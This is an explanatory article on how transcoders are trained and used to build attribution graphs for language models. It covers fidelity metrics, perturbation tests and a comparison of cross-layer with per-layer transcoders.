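# How the training of transcoders affects the circuits traced with them

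## What is a transcoder, and how does it produce an attribution graph?

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate the feed-forward block in each layer of a language model, using units that people find easier to interpret. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior through its internal computations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to trace a computation through them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended the method to produce attribution graphs, which show for a single prompt which units contributed to which others and ultimately to the model's next word.

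An attribution graph describes the model only indirectly, through its transcoders. Two sets of transcoders for the same model can therefore give different graphs for the same prompt, which is why it matters how researchers train the transcoders.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which is the feed-forward block that transcoders imitate. If x is the vector at one token position, a layer computes

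$$x_{mid} = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x,\ \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x_{next} = x_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

Both blocks add their output to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Circuit tracing relies on this because a sum can be separated into the contributions of its terms.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights for how much the current token takes from each earlier one. The head then applies a linear transformation to the earlier tokens' vectors and adds the results to the current token's vector in those proportions. The MLP handles each token separately. In outline, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix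 to get a vector the size of the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

### Why neurons are hard to read

An MLP is hard to explain neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer stores 5,000 concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off one concept then also picks up a little of any concept whose direction overlaps with it. The network can tolerate this interference when concepts are rare, since few of them are present on any one token.

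Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a neuron also responds to several concepts when the concepts' directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. In both cases, it is awkward to explain the network in terms of individual neurons.

Sparse autoencoders were the first widely used remedy. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector from inside the model, expands it into a much longer list of numbers that are almost all zero, and reconstructs the same vector from that list. The few nonzero entries often correspond to recognizable concepts. A sparse autoencoder therefore describes what the model represents at one location, but not how the MLP turned one representation into the next.

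Suppose that one autoencoder has a unit for Polish surnames just before an MLP, and another autoencoder has some unit of interest just after it. How much does the surname unit contribute to the later one? The path between them runs through the MLP, and an autoencoder direction is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If z is the activation of the earlier unit, z′ that of the later unit and y the MLP's activation, the standard estimate of the contribution is

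$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor changes with the input, so a researcher who measures the connection on one prompt can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later unit, or whether the Polish surnames have no such effect on some other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe the problem as decomposing representations when circuit analysis needs to decompose computations.

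### The transcoder

A transcoder keeps the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder and changes the target. It receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier proposals, which had named it without exploring it in detail, and define the network as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the MLP's input and z is the list of feature activations, usually far longer than x. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A feature is one entry of z, together with two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature activates. The feature then adds its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the prediction, scaled by the activation. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of the active features' decoder vectors, plus a constant.

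Training minimizes two terms:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared error trains the transcoder to match the MLP's output. The second term, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient λ, penalizes activity and drives most features to zero on any given token. Without this penalty, the transcoder could spread each output over thousands of features and would be no easier to interpret than the MLP. A larger λ leaves fewer features active per token but makes the match less accurate.

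Two numbers describe where a transcoder stands in this tradeoff. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the squared error divided by the variance of the target:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } \|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

where y is the MLP's true output, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average output. For example, a transcoder with 8 active features on one token and 12 on the next has an L0 of 10, and a mean squared error of 10 against a variance of 50 gives an FVU of 0.2. An FVU of 0 is a perfect match, and always predicting the average output gives an FVU of 1. Published L0 values need some care, because some count one layer and others count all of them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, for instance, allow 360 active features per token in a model with 36 layers, which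 comes to 10 per layer on average.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind test on one layer of the middle-sized model, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. When they replaced the MLP's output with the transcoder's, the model's predictions worsened no more than with an autoencoder of similar sparsity. But Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse on this comparison across six layers of one model. Unequal tuning could explain the disagreement, since each group had optimized its settings for the method it preferred.

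A case study of the small model GPT-2 illustrates the practical benefit. Given the text "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 continues with a two-digit number above 37. Earlier researchers had located much of this computation in one late MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues switched off all but the most relevant features of that MLP's transcoder, did the same with the MLP's own neurons, and compared how well the model still performed. When fewer than 24 features or neurons were kept, the model did better with the features. Several of these features activated on years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years after it. Performance dropped sharply once the 24th feature was included, because that feature raised all the year tokens about equally. Even the full transcoder did not fully match the original MLP's performance.

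More recent work has weakened the case against tracing circuits with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Using a better method for ranking neurons, they found that about 200 neurons could reproduce the model's choice almost perfectly with the rest held at their average values. Circuits of autoencoder features were no sparser. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in 13 public transcoders, roughly half or more of the feature activity in late layers came from features that closely match a single neuron. The learned features were still clearly better at picking out fine-grained concepts. For two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76% of cases,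 while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Transcoders therefore seem to improve on neurons most in early layers and for specific concepts, and less than expected in late layers.

### From transcoders to a graph

Transcoders, unlike autoencoders, make the connections between features simple to calculate. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. To draw the attribution graph for this prompt, a researcher first runs it through the original model and saves the MLP inputs and outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization factors. The encoders then convert the saved MLP inputs into feature activations. In Anthropic's transcoders, on the order of a hundred of the millions of features are active at each token position.

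The graph includes only active features, which keeps it manageable but can hide a cause. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that the name of a well-known person suppresses "can't answer" features. A graph for such a name would omit these features by default, even though the model answers partly because they are inactive.

The next step is to put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. The simplest version of this is the replacement model, in which every MLP output is the transcoders' prediction and everything else runs as usual. Small errors in early layers change the inputs of later ones, so they accumulate. With Anthropic's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token agreed with the original's on only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original model had answered correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.)

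A graph of the replacement model would often explain the wrong output. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only and differs in two ways:

- **Frozen nonlinearities.** The attention patterns keep the values from the original run. So do the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale under control. Both normally depend on the input, and fixing them turns attention and normalization into linear operations.
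- **Added errors.** At every layer and token, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoders' prediction goes back in as a constant vector.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model because error terms correct for the transcoder's inaccuracies. The outputs would match even with a poor transcoder, but the error terms would be larger. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it nearby. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean something separate, that the local replacement model also computes by the same steps as the original.

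The graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features (one node for each token on which a feature is active), the errors, and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoders don't explain what produces them. In one test, a user asked for malicious code in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

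An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of the source and w the linear weight that connects the two. For two features on the same token, linked only through the residual stream, w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, apart from the fixed normalization factor. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 4 and this dot product is 0.5. The edge then has a weight of 2. If the source sits on an earlier token, its decoder vector first passes through an attention head. With a frozen attention weight of 0.25 and a dot product of 0.8 after the head's transformation, the contribution is 4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The full weight adds up all such paths. Apart from constant bias terms, a feature's incoming edges sum to its value before the activation function, so the graph accounts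 for that value completely.

For paths through the residual stream, the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights and is the same on every prompt. Autoencoders lacked this property. Shi and colleagues caution that it is a property of the transcoders, and applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoders approximate its MLPs well. No one has derived a bound on how far an approximation error can distort the edges.

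A single backward pass, the operation that also computes gradients during training, gives all the edges into one target. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source implementation that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. It starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and works back to the prompt.

### Pruning and reading the graph

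Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute value of every edge and divides the edges into each node by their sum, so that they become shares. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² contains the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

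The algorithm weights B by the probabilities of the output tokens to score each node's direct and indirect influence on the prediction. It keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers set these thresholds by hand as a compromise. Because of the absolute values, a node that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

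Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers group related ones by hand. In the Michael Jordan graph, this revealed two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other led from the name to features for basketball, which raised "basketball" and lowered "football". When the researchers suppressed either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group in the original model, the probability of "basketball" changed a lot but the other group changed much less, as expected if the paths are parallel.

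A graph of this type shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended where it did, because the analysis treats attention patterns as fixed. For some prompts, this omits the main part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traced the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but did not show the likely mechanism, in which an attention head attends to a word that previously followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the label "(B)" without showing how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Better transcoders would not help, since they replace only the MLPs.

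### Four choices in building a transcoder

Researchers have changed the original transcoder design in four ways. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers, instead of only its own layer as in a per-layer transcoder. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from its input directly to its output, alongside the sparse features. To limit the number of active features, most recent transcoders use either JumpReLU, which passes a value only above a threshold learned for each feature, or TopK, which keeps the k strongest features on each token. The training loss can measure either the error in each layer's output, as in the formula above, or the effect of that error on later layers and the model's final prediction, which is called end-to-end training.

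## How is the fidelity of an attribution graph measured?

Because error terms guarantee that the local replacement model's output matches the original's, matching outputs are no evidence that an attribution graph is a good one. Ameisen and colleagues separate three properties that a graph should have:

- **Sufficiency.** Features account for most of the computation, and error nodes for little of it.
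- **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The original model takes the steps that the graph shows.
- **Interpretability.** A person can understand the features and follow the paths between them.

A graph can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a graph that uses every MLP neuron as a node needs no error nodes, but it is hard to read. Researchers therefore measure each property separately, using the replacement and completeness scores for sufficiency, perturbation tests for faithfulness, and path length and automated ratings of features for interpretability.

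### The influence matrix

The two scores and the path length use the matrices A and B from the pruning step. A_{v,u} is the share of node v's input that comes from node u. Each row of A adds to 1, except the rows for tokens and errors, which are all zeros because those nodes have no inputs. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and B_{t,u} is the total influence of u on the output token t over paths of every length. B is a sum of powers of A, and the sum is finite because the graph has no loops, which makes the powers zero beyond the length of the longest path.

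### Replacement and completeness scores

Anyone who follows a path backwards from the output ends up at either a token of the prompt or an error node, so the influences of all tokens and errors on the output add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part of this total:

$$\mathrm{Replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score looks at one node at a time. Let f_v be the share of node v's input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. Completeness is the average of f_v, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

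$$\mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The sums cover the features and the output node itself. In Zhuo and colleagues' definition, the output node has a weight of 1.

Consider a graph with one token, two features and one output, where each row lists the sources of a node's input:

| Node | Token | F1 | F2 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
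| F2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Output | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Three paths lead from the token to the output:

- token → F1 → output, with a strength of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- token → F2 → output, with a strength of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- token → F1 → F2 → output, with a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The replacement score is their sum, 0.66. The other 0.34 comes from errors.

For completeness, F1 has an influence of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 on the output, and F2 also has 0.6. The non-error shares are 0.8 for F1, 0.8 for F2 and 0.9 for the output. The score is

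$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.9}{0.6 + 0.6 + 1} = \frac{1.86}{2.2} \approx 0.85$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, while the replacement score counts only paths from input to output that avoid errors at every step. The gap grows with path length. In a chain where every node takes 80% of its input from the node before it and the rest from errors, completeness is 0.8 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two edges and 0.41 for four. Shorter paths can therefore raise the replacement score even if each feature's inputs are no better explained. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

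Researchers usually compute both scores before pruning. They can also score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as errors, which shows how much pruning lowers the scores. For a prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The graph pruned at the default setting had 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their paper, which show even less, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem.

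### What the two scores miss

Because the scores use absolute values, they don't show when inputs cancel out. Suppose a node receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error. Its total input is 2, half of which comes from the error. But the error makes up only 1/20 of the absolute values, so the node counts as 95% explained. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this would raise the error's share only to 1/11, still far from half.

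The scores also depend on L0. When more features are active on each token, influence has more paths that avoid the error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues compared a JumpReLU transcoder with 452 active features per token, counted over all layers, to a TopK transcoder with 360. The JumpReLU transcoder had a worse FVU (32% against 28%) but a slightly higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577), which they attribute to its larger number of active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph of all MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, so they compared transcoders with neurons at equal L0. In the L0 range that researchers normally use, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLPs reduced to the same number of active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

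The scores also depend on the choice of prompts, so scores from different sets of prompts are hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 short texts, and Zhuo and colleagues used 100. Both groups left out trivial predictions. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the right token with a probability below about 82%, and the token was rare in the training text and had not already appeared in the prompt. This excludes simple copying, but also every mistake the model makes, which a researcher may well want a graph to explain. The length of the prompts also affects the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores for graphs of sparse autoencoder features on 300 conversations, and both rose as the conversations grew from two turns to six.

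Both scores also exclude how attention patterns form, so they do not fall when a graph omits why the model attended to a certain word.

### Running the replacement model without corrections

A stricter test of sufficiency is how often the plain replacement model, without error terms or frozen attention, predicts the same next token as the original. With Anthropic's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two predictions matched on half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can spoil the result. The transcoders also receive unfamiliar inputs, since they were trained on the original model's activations but here each layer receives what the earlier transcoders produced.

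The match rate describes a set of transcoders, not the graph for a particular prompt. A graph can still be informative on a prompt where the uncorrected model fails, if the errors that caused the failure had little to do with the steps of interest. The rate is also crude, because a switch between two nearly tied words counts the same as a nonsensical answer. Two models can also agree on the next word but compute it differently.

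### Perturbation tests

None of these measures can establish that the steps in a graph are real. Suppose two signals always occur together in the training text, and an MLP responds to only one of them. A transcoder that used the other signal instead could still reconstruct the MLP's output without error on such text, and its graphs could score perfectly while showing the wrong cause. Ameisen and colleagues note more generally that a transcoder with zero error on its training data may still have learned a different function from the model's.

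To detect such a mismatch, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the consequences fit the graph. A typical test has three steps:

1. Use the graph to estimate how much a feature influences a later feature or the output.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt, but with the feature's contribution to the MLP outputs removed, reversed or amplified.
3. Measure how much the later feature or the output changed, and compare this with the estimate.

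The second step has to use the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) notes that the results of perturbing the local replacement model agree with the graph by definition, because the graph comes from that model. *DifFRACT* applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. In a test that removed one feature at a time from the original network, its per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders had been in a similar test on a language model.

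Each cross-layer feature contributes to several MLP outputs, so a test that changes one can count the same effect twice. For example, if a researcher changes a feature's contribution at layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already alter what the model's own MLP computes at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer in advance, hold them at those values, and let the model respond only after that layer. An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features at every layer. It includes indirect effects within the chosen range, but repeated encoding and decoding can let errors build up.

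With attention fixed, the direct effect of feature A on feature B follows almost entirely from A's decoder vector and B's encoder vector, so a test of that one edge nearly always succeeds and provides little evidence of fidelity. A more informative test checks whether changing A also affects a feature C that depends on B, because that effect has to pass through the model's own MLPs.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and recorded the activations of later features. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. However, the comparison between features used only the size of each effect,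 so an effect in the wrong direction would have counted as a success if it had the right size.

They also tested the local replacement model as a whole, by making the same change in it and in the original model and comparing how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore describe effects over the next few layers more reliably than effects over a long chain of steps. The test kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so it could not detect effects on attention.

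Most case studies use a looser form of perturbation test. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they multiplied these features by −4 and strengthened a group of "California" features by a factor of ten, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards the answer, but weaker evidence for the sizes of the edges, because the changes were so large and affected whole groups of features at once.

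Ameisen and colleagues also often had to reverse features because setting them to zero was not enough to change an answer. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. They usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Even then, the outcome can differ from what a simple reading of the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

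A failed test is not conclusive either. When researchers remove a feature, previously inactive parts of the model may compensate, making a real step appear unimportant. The same can happen when several mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel, because the model may still produce the answer when one of them is removed.

### Path length and automated interpretability scores

Path length measures how many steps a reader has to follow. It is the average number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, weighted by the strength of each path:

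$$\text{Mean path length} = \frac{\sum_{n} n \sum_{e} (A^n)_{t,e}}{\sum_{e} B_{t,e}}$$

The denominator is the replacement score, so only paths without error nodes count. In the example above, the two-edge paths have a combined strength of 0.42 and the three-edge path has a strength of 0.24. The mean is (2 × 0.42 + 3 × 0.24) / 0.66, or about 2.4 edges.

A shorter path is easier to read, but it may be short because the graph skips steps that the model takes. Errors also lower the average path length, because longer paths lose more of their strength to errors. Path length does not depend on whether people can interpret the features along the path.

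Researchers commonly use a language model to measure how interpretable a feature is. They give the model the texts on which the feature is most active, and it describes what those texts have in common. The feature's score depends on how well this description predicts where else the feature is active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presented similar tests graded by a language model, and Ameisen and colleagues used two of them. To compare features fairly with neurons, they also used the scores to set a cutoff below which they ignored neuron activations. They chose the cutoff so that neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders.

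A plausible description of a feature can still be wrong. Judging from example texts alone, Anthropic's researchers thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5. Its activations on all pairs of two-digit numbers showed that it detected a 6 and a 9 being added, which is an earlier step in the calculation. A description can also be accurate for a feature that the network does not use. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

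These scores rate features one at a time, but people reading a graph mostly work with groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues made their groups by hand and did not measure whether they make sense, leaving readers to check.

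## What is gained by letting a feature write to all later layers?

A feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later layer, while a feature of a per-layer transcoder (PLT) has only one decoder vector. A single CLT feature can therefore replace a series of similar PLT features in consecutive layers, which makes attribution graphs shorter and easier to read. However, in a deep model, a CLT has many times more parameters than a PLT with the same number of features.

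### The equations

Let x^ℓ be the vector that the MLP at layer ℓ receives for one token, and y^ℓ the MLP's output. In the design of Ameisen and colleagues, each layer has its own encoder, which turns x^ℓ into feature activations:

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

The prediction of an MLP's output then adds up what the features of that layer and of all earlier layers write to it:

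$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

In a three-layer model, for example, the prediction for layer 3 has three terms, one each for the features at layers 1, 2 and 3. The CLT needs six decoder matrices, while PLTs need three. Keeping only the terms with ℓ′ = ℓ reduces the CLT to a set of PLTs.

The reconstruction loss is the squared error summed over all L layers:

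$$L_{rec} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$$

A feature at layer 1 contributes to every prediction, so the errors at all layers affect how training adjusts it. Researchers therefore have to train all layers of a CLT together, but can train PLTs one at a time.

A second term penalizes activity:

$$L_{sparse} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

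Here W_{dec,i}^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i concatenated, and c is a constant. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature incurs a penalty of about λ, however many layers it writes to.

This penalty is smaller when one feature writes to many layers than when each layer has its own feature. Suppose seven consecutive MLPs each add a vector of length 1 for the same concept, and c times the activation is 1. Seven PLT features would have a total penalty of 7λ tanh(1) ≈ 5.3λ. A single CLT feature with seven decoder vectors of length 1 has a joined vector of length √7 ≈ 2.6, so its penalty would be only λ tanh(2.6) ≈ 0.99λ. Training therefore favors the single feature whenever its activation at the first layer predicts the later outputs well enough.

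The extra decoder vectors also change the edges of the graph. Between two features on the same token, the weight now includes everything that the source writes before the target's layer:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell} \cdot e_t$$

where d_s^ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and ℓ_s and ℓ_t are their layers. (As before, this leaves out the fixed normalization factor and paths through attention.) If a feature at layer 1 has an activation of 4, and its decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 with the encoder vector of a feature at layer 4, the edge has a weight of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The graph shows this as one edge and does not show at which layer each part was added to the residual stream.

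### Why consecutive layers repeat a feature

CLTs are useful because language models often strengthen the same information over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues link this to the length of the residual stream vector, which grows exponentially with depth in many models, including their 18-layer one. Because of normalization, if the length doubles between two layers, anything an earlier layer wrote counts for half as much, unless the layers in between write more of it. MLPs at several layers may therefore add similar vectors on the same token just so that later layers can still use the information.

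A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has to learn a separate feature at each layer to represent the same concept. These features appear in the attribution graph as a chain, and a reader has to check each one to find out that they mean the same thing. If the PLT at one layer never learned the feature, that layer's contribution ends up in an error node, and the reader may not be able to trace the path further back.

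Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced that path. The CLT graph is easier to read, though researchers disagree about whether such graphs leave out steps that the model takes.

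CLT features differ in how many layers they cover. Some mainly help to reconstruct one layer or a few, others have strong outputs all the way to the end of the model, and most are in between.

### The comparison on Anthropic's 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on their 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. They give the following figures for example graphs:

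| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path length | An analogy about capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | A text from the patent office | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | The same text | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Each row compares two graphs for a single prompt, and each path length is an average over the paths in one graph. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted averages over a larger set of prompts. Paths were again shorter with the CLT, and switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the two scores more than any other change in method. Adding more features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

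Since the completeness scores are nearly equal, most of the gap in replacement scores could come from path length. If every edge on a path retains the share given by the completeness score, a CLT path with 2.3 edges retains 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, and a PLT path with 3.7 edges retains 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These values are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. A path with the PLT's completeness score and the CLT's length would retain 0.56. The calculation is rough, particularly because the path lengths come from a different prompt. But it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes largely from its shorter paths and is only weak evidence that CLT features capture more of what the MLPs compute.

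Other measures are better evidence of that because they do not depend on paths. At the same total number of features, the plain replacement model predicted the original's next token more often with a CLT than with PLTs. CLTs also had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity and better automated interpretability scores. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% with an L0 of 88. That L0 counts all layers, so an average of about five features per layer were active on each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had a larger error, 21.7%, despite an L0 of 235.

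However, with 10 million features in both cases, the CLT has five times as many parameters as the PLTs, so part of its advantage may be due to its size. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so the transcoders cover 17 layers. The PLTs have 17 encoder and 17 decoder matrices, while the CLT has 17 encoder and 153 decoder matrices.

Perturbation tests showed a much smaller difference between CLTs and PLTs. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the directions of the shifts agreed about equally well for both. One layer after the change, PLTs had the lower normalized squared error. Over several more layers, errors grew slightly faster with the largest PLTs, possibly because influence passes through more steps in a PLT. The comparison covers changes to features at one early layer, and the results depend on how the researchers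 scaled the changes. Still, the tests give little reason to think that a CLT graph is more faithful to the model in proportion to its higher replacement score.

### The cost of the extra decoders

The number of decoder matrices in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. In a model with 36 layers, the features at layer 1 need 36 decoder matrices, those at layer 2 need 35, and so on down to one at the last layer, for a total of 36 × 37 / 2 = 666. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the transcoder has 32,768 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 134 million entries.

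| | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrices | 36 | 36 |
| Decoder matrices | 36 | 666 |
| Parameters | 9.7 billion | 94.2 billion |

The CLT is thus almost ten times as large, and 95% of its parameters are in the decoders. For a model with L layers, the size ratio is (L + 3)/4, so the disadvantage grows with depth.

Memory is often the first obstacle. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, found that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for a transcoder's weights. But the standard training algorithm, Adam, also stores two running averages for each parameter, and training became unstable unless these had 32 bits or the researchers took special measures. At 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 bytes per parameter, the CLT above would need about 940 gigabytes before counting gradients and activations,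 which is more than the 640 gigabytes available on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The PLTs would need about 97 gigabytes in total, or less than 3 at any moment if trained one by one.

Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) used *CLT-Forge*, their open-source library for training CLTs, to fit a CLT with about 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They did this on a single machine by splitting the features across eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. They report a size of 27.4 billion parameters, but this counts only the decoders. The encoders add another 3.2 billion, making the CLT more than 20 times as large as the model it is meant to explain.

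The training data also takes up a lot of space, because a CLT needs the MLP inputs and outputs of every layer at once. For 300 million tokens of text, the activations of the same Llama model fill about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing the numbers less precisely and compressing them. Reconstruction quality fell by 2–3%, which they considered acceptable. Computing the activations during training avoids storing them, but is much slower.

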